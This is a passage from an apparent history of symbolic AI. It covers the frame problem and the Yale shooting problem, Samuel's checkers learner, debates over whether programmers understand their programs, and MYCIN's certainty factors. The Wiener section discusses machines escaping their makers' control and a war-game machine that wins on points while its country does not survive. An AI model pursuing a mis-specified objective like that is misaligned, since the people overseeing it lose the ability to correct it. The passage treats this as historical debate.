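Suppose a program reasons about two actions, moving a block and painting it, and two properties, the block's position and its colour. Moving changes the position and painting changes the colour. The designers must also state that moving the block leaves its colour unchanged and that painting it leaves its position unchanged, because ordinary logic does not imply either. With m actions and n properties there are m × n combinations, and most actions leave most properties unchanged. If a household robot has 100 actions and keeps track of 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, its designers need 500 statements about what changes and 99,500 about what does not.

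This undermines the idea of improving a machine merely by making statements to it. To teach the robot one new action, a user would have to state its five effects and then list the 995 properties it leaves unchanged. The user would also need to know all the properties, though McCarthy had hoped to make such knowledge of the machine's contents unnecessary.

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that even the statements about what does change have exceptions. A phone call may fail because the page with the number is missing, someone has inked out the entry, or the line is out of order, and it is always possible to think of another obstacle. They suggested writing that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

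### Jumping to conclusions

Ordinary logic cannot handle rules that hold only "normally", because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. This is a serious defect in a machine that people are supposed to correct by adding sentences. Suppose the Advice Taker has deduced that its user can drive to the airport, and the user then adds that the car has a flat tyre and that nobody can drive a car with a flat tyre. The machine can now deduce both the old conclusion and its opposite, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

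People handle such cases by default reasoning: they accept a conclusion until they learn something that counts against it. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who typically meets his adviser on Thursdays. The student cannot prove that next Thursday will be typical, but he expects a meeting because he has no reason to think otherwise. If he hears that the adviser will be away, he stops expecting one.

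Around 1980, researchers published several nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. The logician Raymond Reiter used rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". McDermott and Jon Doyle designed another. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, one assumes that the only exceptions are those the stated facts make unavoidable.

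Circumscription compares models, which are possible states of affairs in which all the axioms are true. One model ranks below another if it has only some of the other's exceptions and no additional ones. The models with none below them are minimal, and a conclusion follows only if it is true in all of them.

The same facts can have minimal models that contradict each other. Suppose that Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. In one minimal model he is a pacifist and an exceptional Republican, and in the other he is an exceptional Quaker who is not a pacifist, so neither conclusion follows. Hanks and McDermott regard this as the right result, since it is hard to see what else anyone could conclude.

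McCarthy proposed to apply circumscription to the frame problem with the single axiom that every fact stays true through every event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription minimizes abnormalities, so this one sentence replaces the robot's 99,500.

### Load, wait, shoot

Few people had checked whether these logics gave the conclusions that their users intended. According to Hanks and McDermott, logicians mostly studied the technical details, while researchers with practical problems used default rules by intuition and hoped the details would work out. The two Yale researchers chose a story in which everyone knows what should happen. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man with it. They wrote four axioms:

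1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then shooting is abnormal with respect to the man's being alive, and he is dead afterwards.
4. A fact that is true before an event is also true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing. The gun should still be loaded when the shot comes, and the man should die. But circumscription leaves two minimal models:

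| Moment | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Man alive | Man alive |
| After loading | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Man dead | Man alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive, with respect to shooting | Being loaded, with respect to waiting |

Every model of the axioms has at least one abnormality. If nothing abnormal happens during the wait, the gun stays loaded by axiom 4, and axiom 3 makes shooting a loaded gun abnormal. In the intended model, the abnormality occurs at the shot. In the unintended model, it occurs during the wait, when the gun stops being loaded. Axiom 3 then does not apply, so the shot requires no abnormality. Each model has exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so neither model is preferred over the other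 and the axioms permit both.

Minimizing abnormality does rule out other models, such as one in which the man drops dead during the wait while the gun stays loaded. His death adds an abnormality, and axiom 3 still makes the shot abnormal. This model therefore has the intended model's abnormality plus another.

A conclusion has to be true in both minimal models, so circumscription implies only that the man is either alive or dead at the end of the story. It does not prove that he dies, which is what the axioms were written to show.

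Hanks and McDermott traced the fault to the direction of reasoning. A person goes through the story from the beginning, assuming at each step that things are normal, and concludes that the victim dies. But one can also begin at the end and assume that the shot changes nothing. The gun must then have been unloaded by the time of the shot, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait. The logic allows either order. People want the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, but circumscription only compares sets of abnormalities and cannot express "late".

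Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, so the fault was not specific to circumscription. It also did not depend on the situation calculus, since it reappeared when they used a different notation for time. They expanded the argument in *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), after the conference version won a best-paper award.

### Repairs and their assumptions

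One extra sentence repairs the example by stating that being loaded is never abnormal with respect to waiting. This rules out the unintended model, so McCarthy's hope of correcting a machine by stating facts survives to that extent. But circumscription was meant to replace such statements about what an action does not change. If the gunman makes tea instead of waiting, someone must add another. Users would also know to add such a sentence only after discovering the unintended model.

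Researchers quickly looked for general repairs. Yoav Shoham built a logic around the rule that abnormalities happen as late as possible. Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician who worked with McCarthy, extended circumscription so that a person writing a theory could specify which abnormalities to minimise first. Hanks and McDermott accepted that both handled the shooting, but objected that circumscription had lost its original appeal, which was that it was supposed to pick out the right conclusions in any subject. Now a person had to know the right conclusions first and find an axiom to produce them. They complained that "no one really wants to know what follows from circumscription axioms". The preference for late abnormalities is also wrong in some cases. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to think the gun is no longer loaded.

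In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no default reasoning once the axioms are in place. For each property, the author writes one successor state axiom, which gives the complete conditions under which the property is true after an action. For the shooting there are two:

- The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or when it was loaded before and the action was not unloading it.
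- The man is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before and the action was not shooting him with a loaded gun.

Waiting is a different action from unloading, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills him, and this is the only model. The robot with 1,000 properties needs 1,000 such axioms, and their total length depends mainly on the 500 effects.

The words "exactly when" are justified only if the author has listed every action that can affect the property. Reiter acknowledged limits by including "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" in his title, which the reading list *The Situation Calculus* gives in full. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic situation calculus, on which the solution builds, has no hidden events, no simultaneous actions and no account of how long an action takes. Because it has no hidden events, the theory does not cover a thief quietly removing the bullets.

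Successor state axioms also mean that a user can't always give advice just by adding a sentence. Suppose a user adds that dropping the gun in a river unloads it. The existing axiom implies that a loaded gun stays loaded unless someone performs the action of unloading, so the new sentence contradicts it and the user has to revise the axiom instead. Reiter's method makes this fairly easy, because the user can keep a list of effects and generate the axioms from it mechanically, but this is closer to editing a program than to telling a person something.

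Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor state axioms solve the problem of writing down what stays the same, but not the inferential problem of working it out. To produce a complete description of its surroundings after ten actions, a robot that tracks 1,000 properties of them must carry each property forward ten times, although hardly any have changed. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead updates the description as a whole, changing only the parts that an action affects.

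The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, starts from events and when they happen. A property is true at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event since then has ended it. In a version that Murray Shanahan developed in the 1990s, circumscription first limits the events and their effects to those that the stated facts require, and then the rule about persistence applies. Nobody has stated that waiting unloads the gun, so it stays loaded, and the theory no longer allows an outcome in which the gun is unloaded without explanation and the man survives. This assumes, but only by default, that the author has listed all the relevant events and effects. If the user adds that someone took out the bullets before the shot, the conclusion that the man dies no longer follows. In this respect, the theory comes closer than Reiter's axioms to what McCarthy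 had wanted in 1959.

Reiter had proposed a default rule for persistence in 1980. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts that it remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications. Whether the default works depends partly on how the effects of actions are written. In ordinary logic, "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills him" also implies "if he survived, the gun was not loaded", and this inference leads to the unintended model. A rule in a logic program works only from its condition to its conclusion.

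The four shooting axioms take a minute to read, yet two specialists found it "somewhat of a surprise" that they had more than one outcome. Reading the axioms was not enough to predict their consequences. Hanks and McDermott could still list both minimal models and explain where the second one came from, and others then found several ways to remove it. But everyone involved knew the intended answer and had only two outcomes to compare. An unintended model might be much harder to notice in a theory with thousands of axioms.

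### McDermott against the logicists

McDermott (1987) drew a much broader conclusion in *A critique of pure reason*. In 1978 Hayes had called for an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic, without worrying about the programs that would use it. Cyc, begun in 1984, became the largest attempt to state common sense explicitly. McDermott counted himself among the people who had tried to write such knowledge in logic, and he argued that their progress was slow because they had wrongly assumed that a large part of reasoning is deduction. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is not deducing the cause.

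In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy (1986) agreed that inferring the cause takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. But he considered logic "the only game in town", and predicted that anyone who devised another general way to express common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

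McCarthy was cheerful about the shooting problem. His group had produced two formalisms that solved it, and he wrote that the solution had taken only a few months and was quite general. He added that McDermott could no doubt find new problems, and that "we logicists will keep at it". This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, and the later work of Reiter and Shanahan supports it. It is less helpful to someone who wants to rely on a particular theory, because that theory may already contain problems that nobody has noticed.

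The two sides also returned to Bar-Hillel's question about choosing relevant facts. Logicists could reply that a second theory, a "meta-theory", would specify how to use the first, much as McCarthy had planned to state the Advice Taker's heuristics as sentences. McDermott answered that there was nothing to say about this idea in general and too much to say in any given case. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, agreed that such theories have to be rich and complex, but thought McDermott had not looked for a practical way to build them. McCarthy did not use the meta-theory as a defence, because he thought the facts themselves must be right as well.

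Carl Hewitt of MIT thought McDermott's analysis was too shallow. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) objected that the debate concentrated on incomplete knowledge and neglected inconsistency and conflict. The Advice Taker would have had this problem as soon as two people, each unaware of what the other had said, gave it sensible but conflicting advice.

McDermott's former collaborator Doyle accepted most of the critique but rejected its practical conclusion. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argued that reasoning is an activity, and that whether an inference is worth making depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. He wrote that two machines with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. On this view, stating more facts cannot be enough to direct a machine. But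 Doyle thought McDermott was too pessimistic in supposing that researchers had no choice but to start programming right away. He wanted them to write down a machine's preferences and plans first, because these are much harder to understand from program code than from a programmer's own explanation. The machine would not need to reason from the written account, but the account could help people understand what they were building.

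## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute over whether programmers understand their programs

When Doyle complained that code was hard to understand, computer scientists had been arguing for more than 25 years about whether programmers understand their own programs. An early dispute was about a program that learned to play checkers.

Arthur Samuel was an engineer at IBM who worked on machine learning in his spare time. His first checkers program ran in 1952, and a version that could learn followed in 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained that he had decided against a neural network because the networks anyone could then build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He gave his program an explicit structure and let it learn only certain things within that structure, mainly how much weight to give each feature of a position.

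### A score made of named features

The program looks ahead from the current position, generating its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It usually goes at least three moves deep, and further when captures are pending. It then scores the positions it has reached. The most important part of the score is the advantage in pieces, with two kings worth three men. The rest is a weighted sum of features such as these:

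- **CENT** gives a side one point for each of its men on eight central squares.
- **EXPOS** gives it one point for each of its pieces that stands between two empty squares on a diagonal.
- **POLE** gives it one point for each of its men with only empty squares around it.

Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. For each feature, it took the difference between the two sides. The arithmetic is the same as in the single neural unit for the lamp, but here every input has a definition a checkers player can follow.

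In an invented position, the two sides have equal pieces and only two features count, central men with a weight of 4 and exposed pieces with a weight of −2. The machine has three men in the centre and its opponent has one, a difference of 2. The machine has four exposed pieces and its opponent has one, a difference of 3. The score is 2 × 4 + 3 × (−2) = 2, slightly in the machine's favour.

The program can't count on the opponent to help it reach the position with the highest score, so it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 9 and −4, while another allows replies that lead to 2 and 5. The first move is worth −4 and the second is worth 2, so the program plays the second. This procedure is called minimax.

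### One adjustment of the weights

To improve the weights, the program needs a better judgement to compare its scores with. Samuel noticed that looking ahead already provided one, because a score reached that way is usually more reliable than a score of the position as it stands.

Suppose the program saves the score of 2 from the example. On its next turn, it looks ahead from the new position and gets 10. The difference of +8 suggests that the first score was too low. CENT had therefore moved that score in the right direction by raising it for the central men, while EXPOS had wrongly lowered it.

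For each feature, the program keeps a correlation, a running measure between −1 and 1 of how often the feature has pointed the right way. Early in training, each new case moves the correlation one-sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the feature pointed the right way, or towards −1 if it pointed the wrong way. For example, CENT's correlation would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 if CENT pointed the right way, and EXPOS's would fall from 0.12 to 0.05 if EXPOS pointed the wrong way.

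The program then sets the weights from these correlations. The feature with the highest correlation gets a fixed maximum weight, here 4. If its correlation is at least *n* times another feature's, but less than *n* + 1 times, its weight is 2^*n* times the other feature's. Before the update, 0.20 was between one and two times 0.12, so CENT had twice the weight of EXPOS. Now 0.25 is five times 0.05, so CENT has 32 times the weight, and the weight of EXPOS shrinks from −2 to −1/8. With the new weights, the original position scores about 7.6, much closer to 10.

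A positive difference might mean only that the opponent had blundered, and Samuel found that bad play did mislead the program. He later made it more cautious about changing its weights when the difference was positive. For self-play, he set up two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After three failures, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track.

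### What the weights explained, and how well the program played

Samuel could print out the weights at any time, and he studied them during a first series of 28 games. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost that position and later regained it with their signs reversed, so the program rewarded what it had previously penalised, or the other way round. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic and none too stable".

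A second series went more smoothly, and he published the weights as they stood after 42 games. The largest, 262,144, belonged to MOC 2, one of four yes-or-no combinations of safe mobility and control of the centre. The next largest, 65,536, was for kings in the centre. The definitions of the two terms don't explain why one should matter four times as much as the other. The weights also don't match the rule in the same paper, by which the terms' correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 should make the first weight only twice the second.

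Samuel also reported that a programming error had disabled the transfer of weights from Alpha to Beta during part of the second series. He learned little from the program about how people play. Some concepts that experts seemed to use had "eluded the writer's attempts at definition", and he had found some of the features more or less by accident.

In eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could nevertheless learn to play better than its author. Fairly good amateurs who played it midway through the first series found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed a better-than-average player. It still had not learned to win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

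In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a "self-described" checkers master according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Samuel's work left a false impression that checkers was solved, and that researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Samuel conceded in his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

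### Wiener's two time scales

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw programs like Samuel's as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that learning machines could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

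Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But this may take longer than the machine needs to act, perhaps years or generations. So although people can criticise the machine in theory, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

He added that the power to intervene is useless without information. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still fall over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. The owner of a machine may have an off switch and not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his gravest example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game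 do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

Samuel's program supports only part of Wiener's argument. Samuel could not foresee the program's moves or the weights it would end up with, but he could stop it, restore its earlier weights by hand, and study the printout for as long as he liked, and a lost game did no harm. Wiener acknowledged that the danger he described also requires an action too fast or too irrevocable for anyone to correct.

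### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960, reusing Wiener's title and adding "A Refutation". *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on the website Today in Science History, reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, unless it malfunctions, only what has been put into it comes out, and that what look like its intentions are either the programmer's intentions or subsidiary ones it derives from those by rules the programmer specified.

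This is a good answer to the worry that a checkers program might develop goals of its own. But Wiener's argument was mainly about time and information, and does not depend on the machine having a will. Even if everything a machine does comes from its programmer's intentions, the programmer may be unable to foresee their consequences.

An example in Samuel's 1959 paper supports both sides. The programmer has to tell the machine that losing pieces is bad. If he gets the sign of this one term wrong, the program plays "give-away" checkers and gets better at giving its pieces away with practice. Samuel could point out that the goal came entirely from the programmer. Wiener could reply that this is why we should be sure that the purpose in the machine is the one "which we really desire".

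Alan Turing had already distinguished explaining a machine from predicting it in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Samuel's position with a single move was the opposite of the teacher's, since he could trace every step of the calculation afterwards but could not have predicted the move.

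Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an earlier, more hopeful paper by Wiener and judged that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified".

### Minsky's courts

Neither Wiener nor Samuel belonged to the group that had made symbolic AI its programme. Minsky did, and he went further than Wiener in denying that programmers understand their programs. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) attacked the belief that people must know precisely what a computer should do, and how, before they can program it to do it. He thought this belief confused form with content. A programming language forces its users to get the grammar right, but they can write grammatical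 instructions without knowing exactly what the result will be, just as a poet who must write fourteen lines does not have to think more precisely.

Minsky began with the usual picture of a program as a sequence of instructions. His example was Newton's method for square roots, which repeats a few lines of arithmetic until the answer is close enough. Each line is clear, but it takes a mathematical proof to show that the repetition ever reaches an acceptable answer. Until someone supplies the proof, he said, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea".

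For larger programs he preferred to think of a court of law. Bertram Raphael, a student at MIT, had written a program in 1964 that answered questions about facts typed in English. When a user types that one thing "has" another, the program must decide whether this means that the first owns the second or has it as a part. A special routine hears the evidence, roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether the program already knows of something that has the second thing as a part.
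2. It checks whether the program already knows of something that owns it.
3. If only one of these is true, it chooses that meaning. If neither is true, it asks the user to rephrase.
4. If both are true, it checks which of the known cases is related to the first thing. If that doesn't settle the matter, it gives up and asks.

Suppose the program has stored the fact that a chain is part of a bicycle, and someone types that Dick has a chain. By the third step, it concludes that the chain is part of Dick. Raphael pointed out that the program can avoid this mistake if it is first told that John owns a chain. How the program interprets a sentence therefore depends on which sentences came before. McCarthy had wanted people to instruct machines through statements because the order of the statements would matter so little.

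A large program may contain many such courts, each able to call on the others. The programmer has written the principles for every appeal but, according to Minsky, may have only a sketchy idea of when a given court will convene and which others it will consult. Minsky did not consider this bad workmanship, arguing that people need computers because they can rarely work out all these interactions in advance.

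### Minsky's advice-givers

Minsky's third way of picturing a program was as a collection of advice. Warren Teitelman, also at MIT, had built a system called PILOT that let a programmer change a program by typing statements about it. He used it on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. His basic program searched for moves that made progress, but it chose moves that got the missionaries eaten. Teitelman then told the part called "progress" to reject any move that left missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank.

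He could give this advice without knowing much about how "progress" worked or where it was in the program. This is close to what McCarthy had hoped for from the Advice Taker, but Minsky described a drawback. Other advice may already affect "progress". Someone may also have changed another part so that the program never uses "progress" in certain situations, and a missionary gets eaten anyway. The programmer can then either study the whole program and repair the actual fault, or guess at the fault and add another piece of advice.

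The second is quicker, and a program can grow this way for a long time. In the end, Minsky wrote, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know", and watches the program as if it were an unpredictable person. He expected time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, to worsen this. Several programmers would test a program on different examples and insert advice independently. The program would become more effective, "but no one of the programmers will understand it all". Sometimes the additions would make it worse, and perhaps nobody could repair it. He concluded that it is wrong to say a program does only what its programmer told it to do, because there "isn't any one programmer".

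Here one of the founders of symbolic AI flatly rejects the claim that explicit rules leave their author in control. In his 1960 survey, he had still allowed that "in a sense" a computer does only what it is told. The rejection also weakens the claim about knowledge. Newell and Simon treated a working program as a theory, but people can hardly hold a program as a theory if none of them fully understands it.

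Minsky wrote cheerfully about this. He was defending computers against people who thought them too rigid to be creative, and unpredictability helped his case. He compared the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible when a novice plays it. He offered little evidence. He said that programmers had already lost track of "some big programs" but named none, and he credited Samuel's program with play "at the master level", which Samuel's paper of the same year contradicts. In the 1980s, engineers first measured the problem he had described, using a program called XCON that had thousands of rules. AI systems now write large programs too, and some of these may have no human programmer.

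### Winograd and SHRDLU

SHRDLU, the most admired program of the next few years, was built much as Minsky had described. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It held typed conversations about a simulated table of blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved the objects on request. Its routines for grammar, meaning and planning called one another partway through processing a sentence.

One of Winograd's examples was "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." SHRDLU first tries reading "the blue pyramid on the block" as the object to move, and checks whether there is such a pyramid on the table. If there is, "in the box" is the destination. Otherwise, SHRDLU goes back and reads "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination. The reading therefore depends on where the blocks are, and nobody can predict it from the grammatical rules alone.

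Winograd found the program hard to extend, because a change in one routine could alter how others behaved. In his 1973 talk *Breaking the Complexity Barrier (Again)*, he treated the complexity of such programs as an obstacle to further progress. He wanted programming systems that would keep track of how the parts of a program fit together.

However, SHRDLU is weaker evidence for Minsky's view than this suggests. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the program's famous sample conversation line by line, and that nobody had tried to make it good enough for other people to use. SHRDLU may therefore have been hard to extend partly because it covered little beyond its demonstration. A clear program with the same narrow coverage would have been hard to extend too.

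### Weizenbaum's warning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' remarks into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he devoted a chapter to "Incomprehensible Programs". He drew on Wiener and Minsky, but saw danger in what Minsky had described with enthusiasm.

Weizenbaum was thinking mainly of the large systems that armies, governments and companies had come to rely on. Programmers had patched them for years, and many had since left. Nobody still knew the rules these systems used to reach decisions, so nobody could judge whether the rules were good. Nobody dared make substantial changes either, because they might stop a whole system from working. He concluded that such systems could only grow. He made an exception for programs based on a well-established theory, but thought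 these were a small minority.

He also worried about responsibility. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis Ronni Rosenberg wrote under his supervision, quotes his 1972 complaint that "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". He thought that people who defer to a program nobody understands have no theory to dispute and no one to blame.

Weizenbaum did not count such systems or measure how often changes to them failed, so his chapter doesn't establish how common the problem was. But if he was right about any of them, nobody had lasting control of that system, even though the rules in an old payroll or military program are as explicit as any in symbolic AI.

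### Comprehensible to whom, and for what?

Weizenbaum's critics could ask what "incomprehensible" meant, since somebody usually understood something about these systems. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, answered that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which someone uses a system and the criteria that person applies, rather than being intrinsic to the system. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

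Her best example of a large system that people do understand was MACSYMA, an MIT program for calculus and other mathematics. Few of its users knew anything about its code, but they knew the mathematics, so they could say what a correct answer would look like and recognise a wrong one. Integrals are especially easy to check, because users can differentiate the answer and see whether they get the original expression back.

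But Rosenberg saw that such a theory does not help much with repair. A user of MACSYMA may know from calculus that an answer is wrong and have no idea which of its many routines to change. The theory lets people predict what the system should do, but they need to know the code to correct it. A person can therefore understand a system well enough to rely on it in normal use without knowing enough to risk altering it.

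She also rejected the view of Xerox researcher Butler Lampson that the program text "completely defines" a computer system. In the late 1960s, the designers of a computer system for the Bank of America discovered that no set of rules fully governed the bank's work. Staff had handled many unusual transactions case by case. The designers had to write rules where none had existed, and the new system discouraged the personal decisions staff had made before. Someone could understand every line of the resulting program and still not know why it treated customers differently from the way the clerks had. On this view, understanding all the rules is not enough, because they may describe the wrong activity.

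Rosenberg's definition makes disputes about comprehension easier to settle, because each side must say who needs to understand the system and for what purpose. It also makes Weizenbaum's sweeping claim harder to defend, because users may understand a system well enough for their purposes even if nobody understands it in every respect.

### Replies from McCarthy, Kuipers and Moor

Weizenbaum's book had singled out McCarthy for asking "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and answering that there was nothing. That view is consistent with McCarthy's proposal for the Advice Taker. Weizenbaum thought that computers should not replace judges or psychiatrists even if they could. In his 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and was alarmed by its suggestion that scientists should leave certain research undone. He was objecting more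 to Weizenbaum's moral arguments than to his claim that nobody understands large programs.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at the MIT AI laboratory, liked the review but thought the book's shrill tone obscured its good points. His message to McCarthy, *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book* (Kuipers, 1976), addressed the worry that programmers with no grasp of theory would produce intelligent programs and so teach nobody anything about human beings. He considered this "exceedingly unlikely" because he thought the problems of intelligence were too hard to solve without a deep theory. This turns the founders' claim about knowledge into a prediction that anyone who succeeds in building intelligence will have had to understand it first. Rosenblatt had expected the opposite, and the later success of trained neural networks is strong evidence against Kuipers's view.

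Kuipers conceded more about control. He wrote that computers have a much greater capacity than other machines for "independent and unanticipated action", and therefore insisted that a human must be responsible for anything a computer does, at least until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He also thought an intelligent machine would share too little of human culture to serve as a judge or psychiatrist, but he considered this a technical judgement, whereas Weizenbaum had made it a moral one.

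The philosopher James Moor offered a different defence in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that what matters is a computer's competence at a particular kind of decision, which people can investigate like any other matter of fact, by examining how it reaches its decisions or by looking at its record. People already judge experts by their record. A patient can have good reason to trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, even if neither can say exactly how the doctor arrives at them. But Moor argued that people should keep decisions about their basic goals and values for themselves.

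This is a strong reply to the demand that somebody must understand a system completely before anyone relies on it, since hardly any human expert would pass that test. How much a record proves depends on how many cases it contains and how closely they resemble the next one. The victory over Nealey was one game, and people read far too much into it. A good record also offers little reassurance in Wiener's nuclear example, because it can't include real nuclear wars.

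Moor's argument supports relying on a program as it is, but it is much less help to someone who has to change the program, because a program's record applies only to the version that produced it. If several people insert advice into a program, as Minsky described, each insertion may affect decisions that the program used to get right. The programmers can rerun the old cases to check, but without some understanding of the program they won't know which new cases to try.

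## MYCIN and what rules can explain

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics, at first for blood infections and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. People could apply both of Moor's tests, reasoning and record, to the program. A doctor could interrupt it to ask for its reasons, and outside specialists graded its prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

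MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of rules. Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh, made explanation part of the definition. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), he wrote that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself to an expert belongs in "some other category". Scott, Clancey and colleagues at Stanford also had a practical motive, writing in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that they expected experts and other users to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

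Newell and Simon had used production rules as a theory of how people think, but MYCIN's designers had no such aim. Patrick Suppes, a professor on Edward Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, to say whether the program modelled how doctors think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the project's 1984 retrospective, it was meant to do neither, and the group wanted good decisions that doctors could understand. MYCIN is therefore a better test of whether explicit rules make a system understandable than of whether they explain intelligence.

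### Working backwards from the treatment

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and later about 500. Rule 543, for example, applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and doctors have only circumstantial evidence about which organism is responsible. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.4, or one of two other bacteria.

The three lamp rules ran forwards from the facts to the advice. MYCIN runs backwards from the advice it has to give:

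1. It starts with a rule for choosing the best treatment. To apply this rule, it must establish which organisms the treatment should cover.
2. It collects all the rules that draw conclusions about those organisms, including rule 543.
3. It takes the conditions of each rule in order and makes each condition a new goal. For rule 543, it must first establish that the infection is meningitis, so it looks for rules about that.
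4. When it needs a fact that the rules cannot supply, it asks the doctor.

### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan represented this uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 that experts attached to a rule's conclusions. A factor is positive if the evidence raises belief in the conclusion and negative if it lowers it. The 0.4 for *E. coli* is the size of a change in belief, not a 40 per cent chance that the organism is the cause.

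If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half the doubt the first one left, so further evidence can bring the total closer to 1 but never past it. MYCIN multiplies the factors along a chain of rules. It treats a condition as unknown if its total is 0.2 or less.

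This arithmetic could let one opposing rule outweigh many supporting ones. The original version of MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total for to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, so MYCIN disregarded the hypothesis. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. With the new formula, the same evidence gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.99. The group could find this fault because it could inspect every step, and a single change corrected it for every rule.

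A more stubborn problem was that an expert who tidied up the rules by combining or splitting them could change MYCIN's conclusions without changing the rules' logical meaning. In logic, "if A or B or C, then D" is equivalent to three separate rules. But if each rule has a certainty factor of 0.4 and all three conditions hold, the separate rules together give D a factor of 0.78, while the single rule gives it 0.4.

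### Asking WHY and HOW

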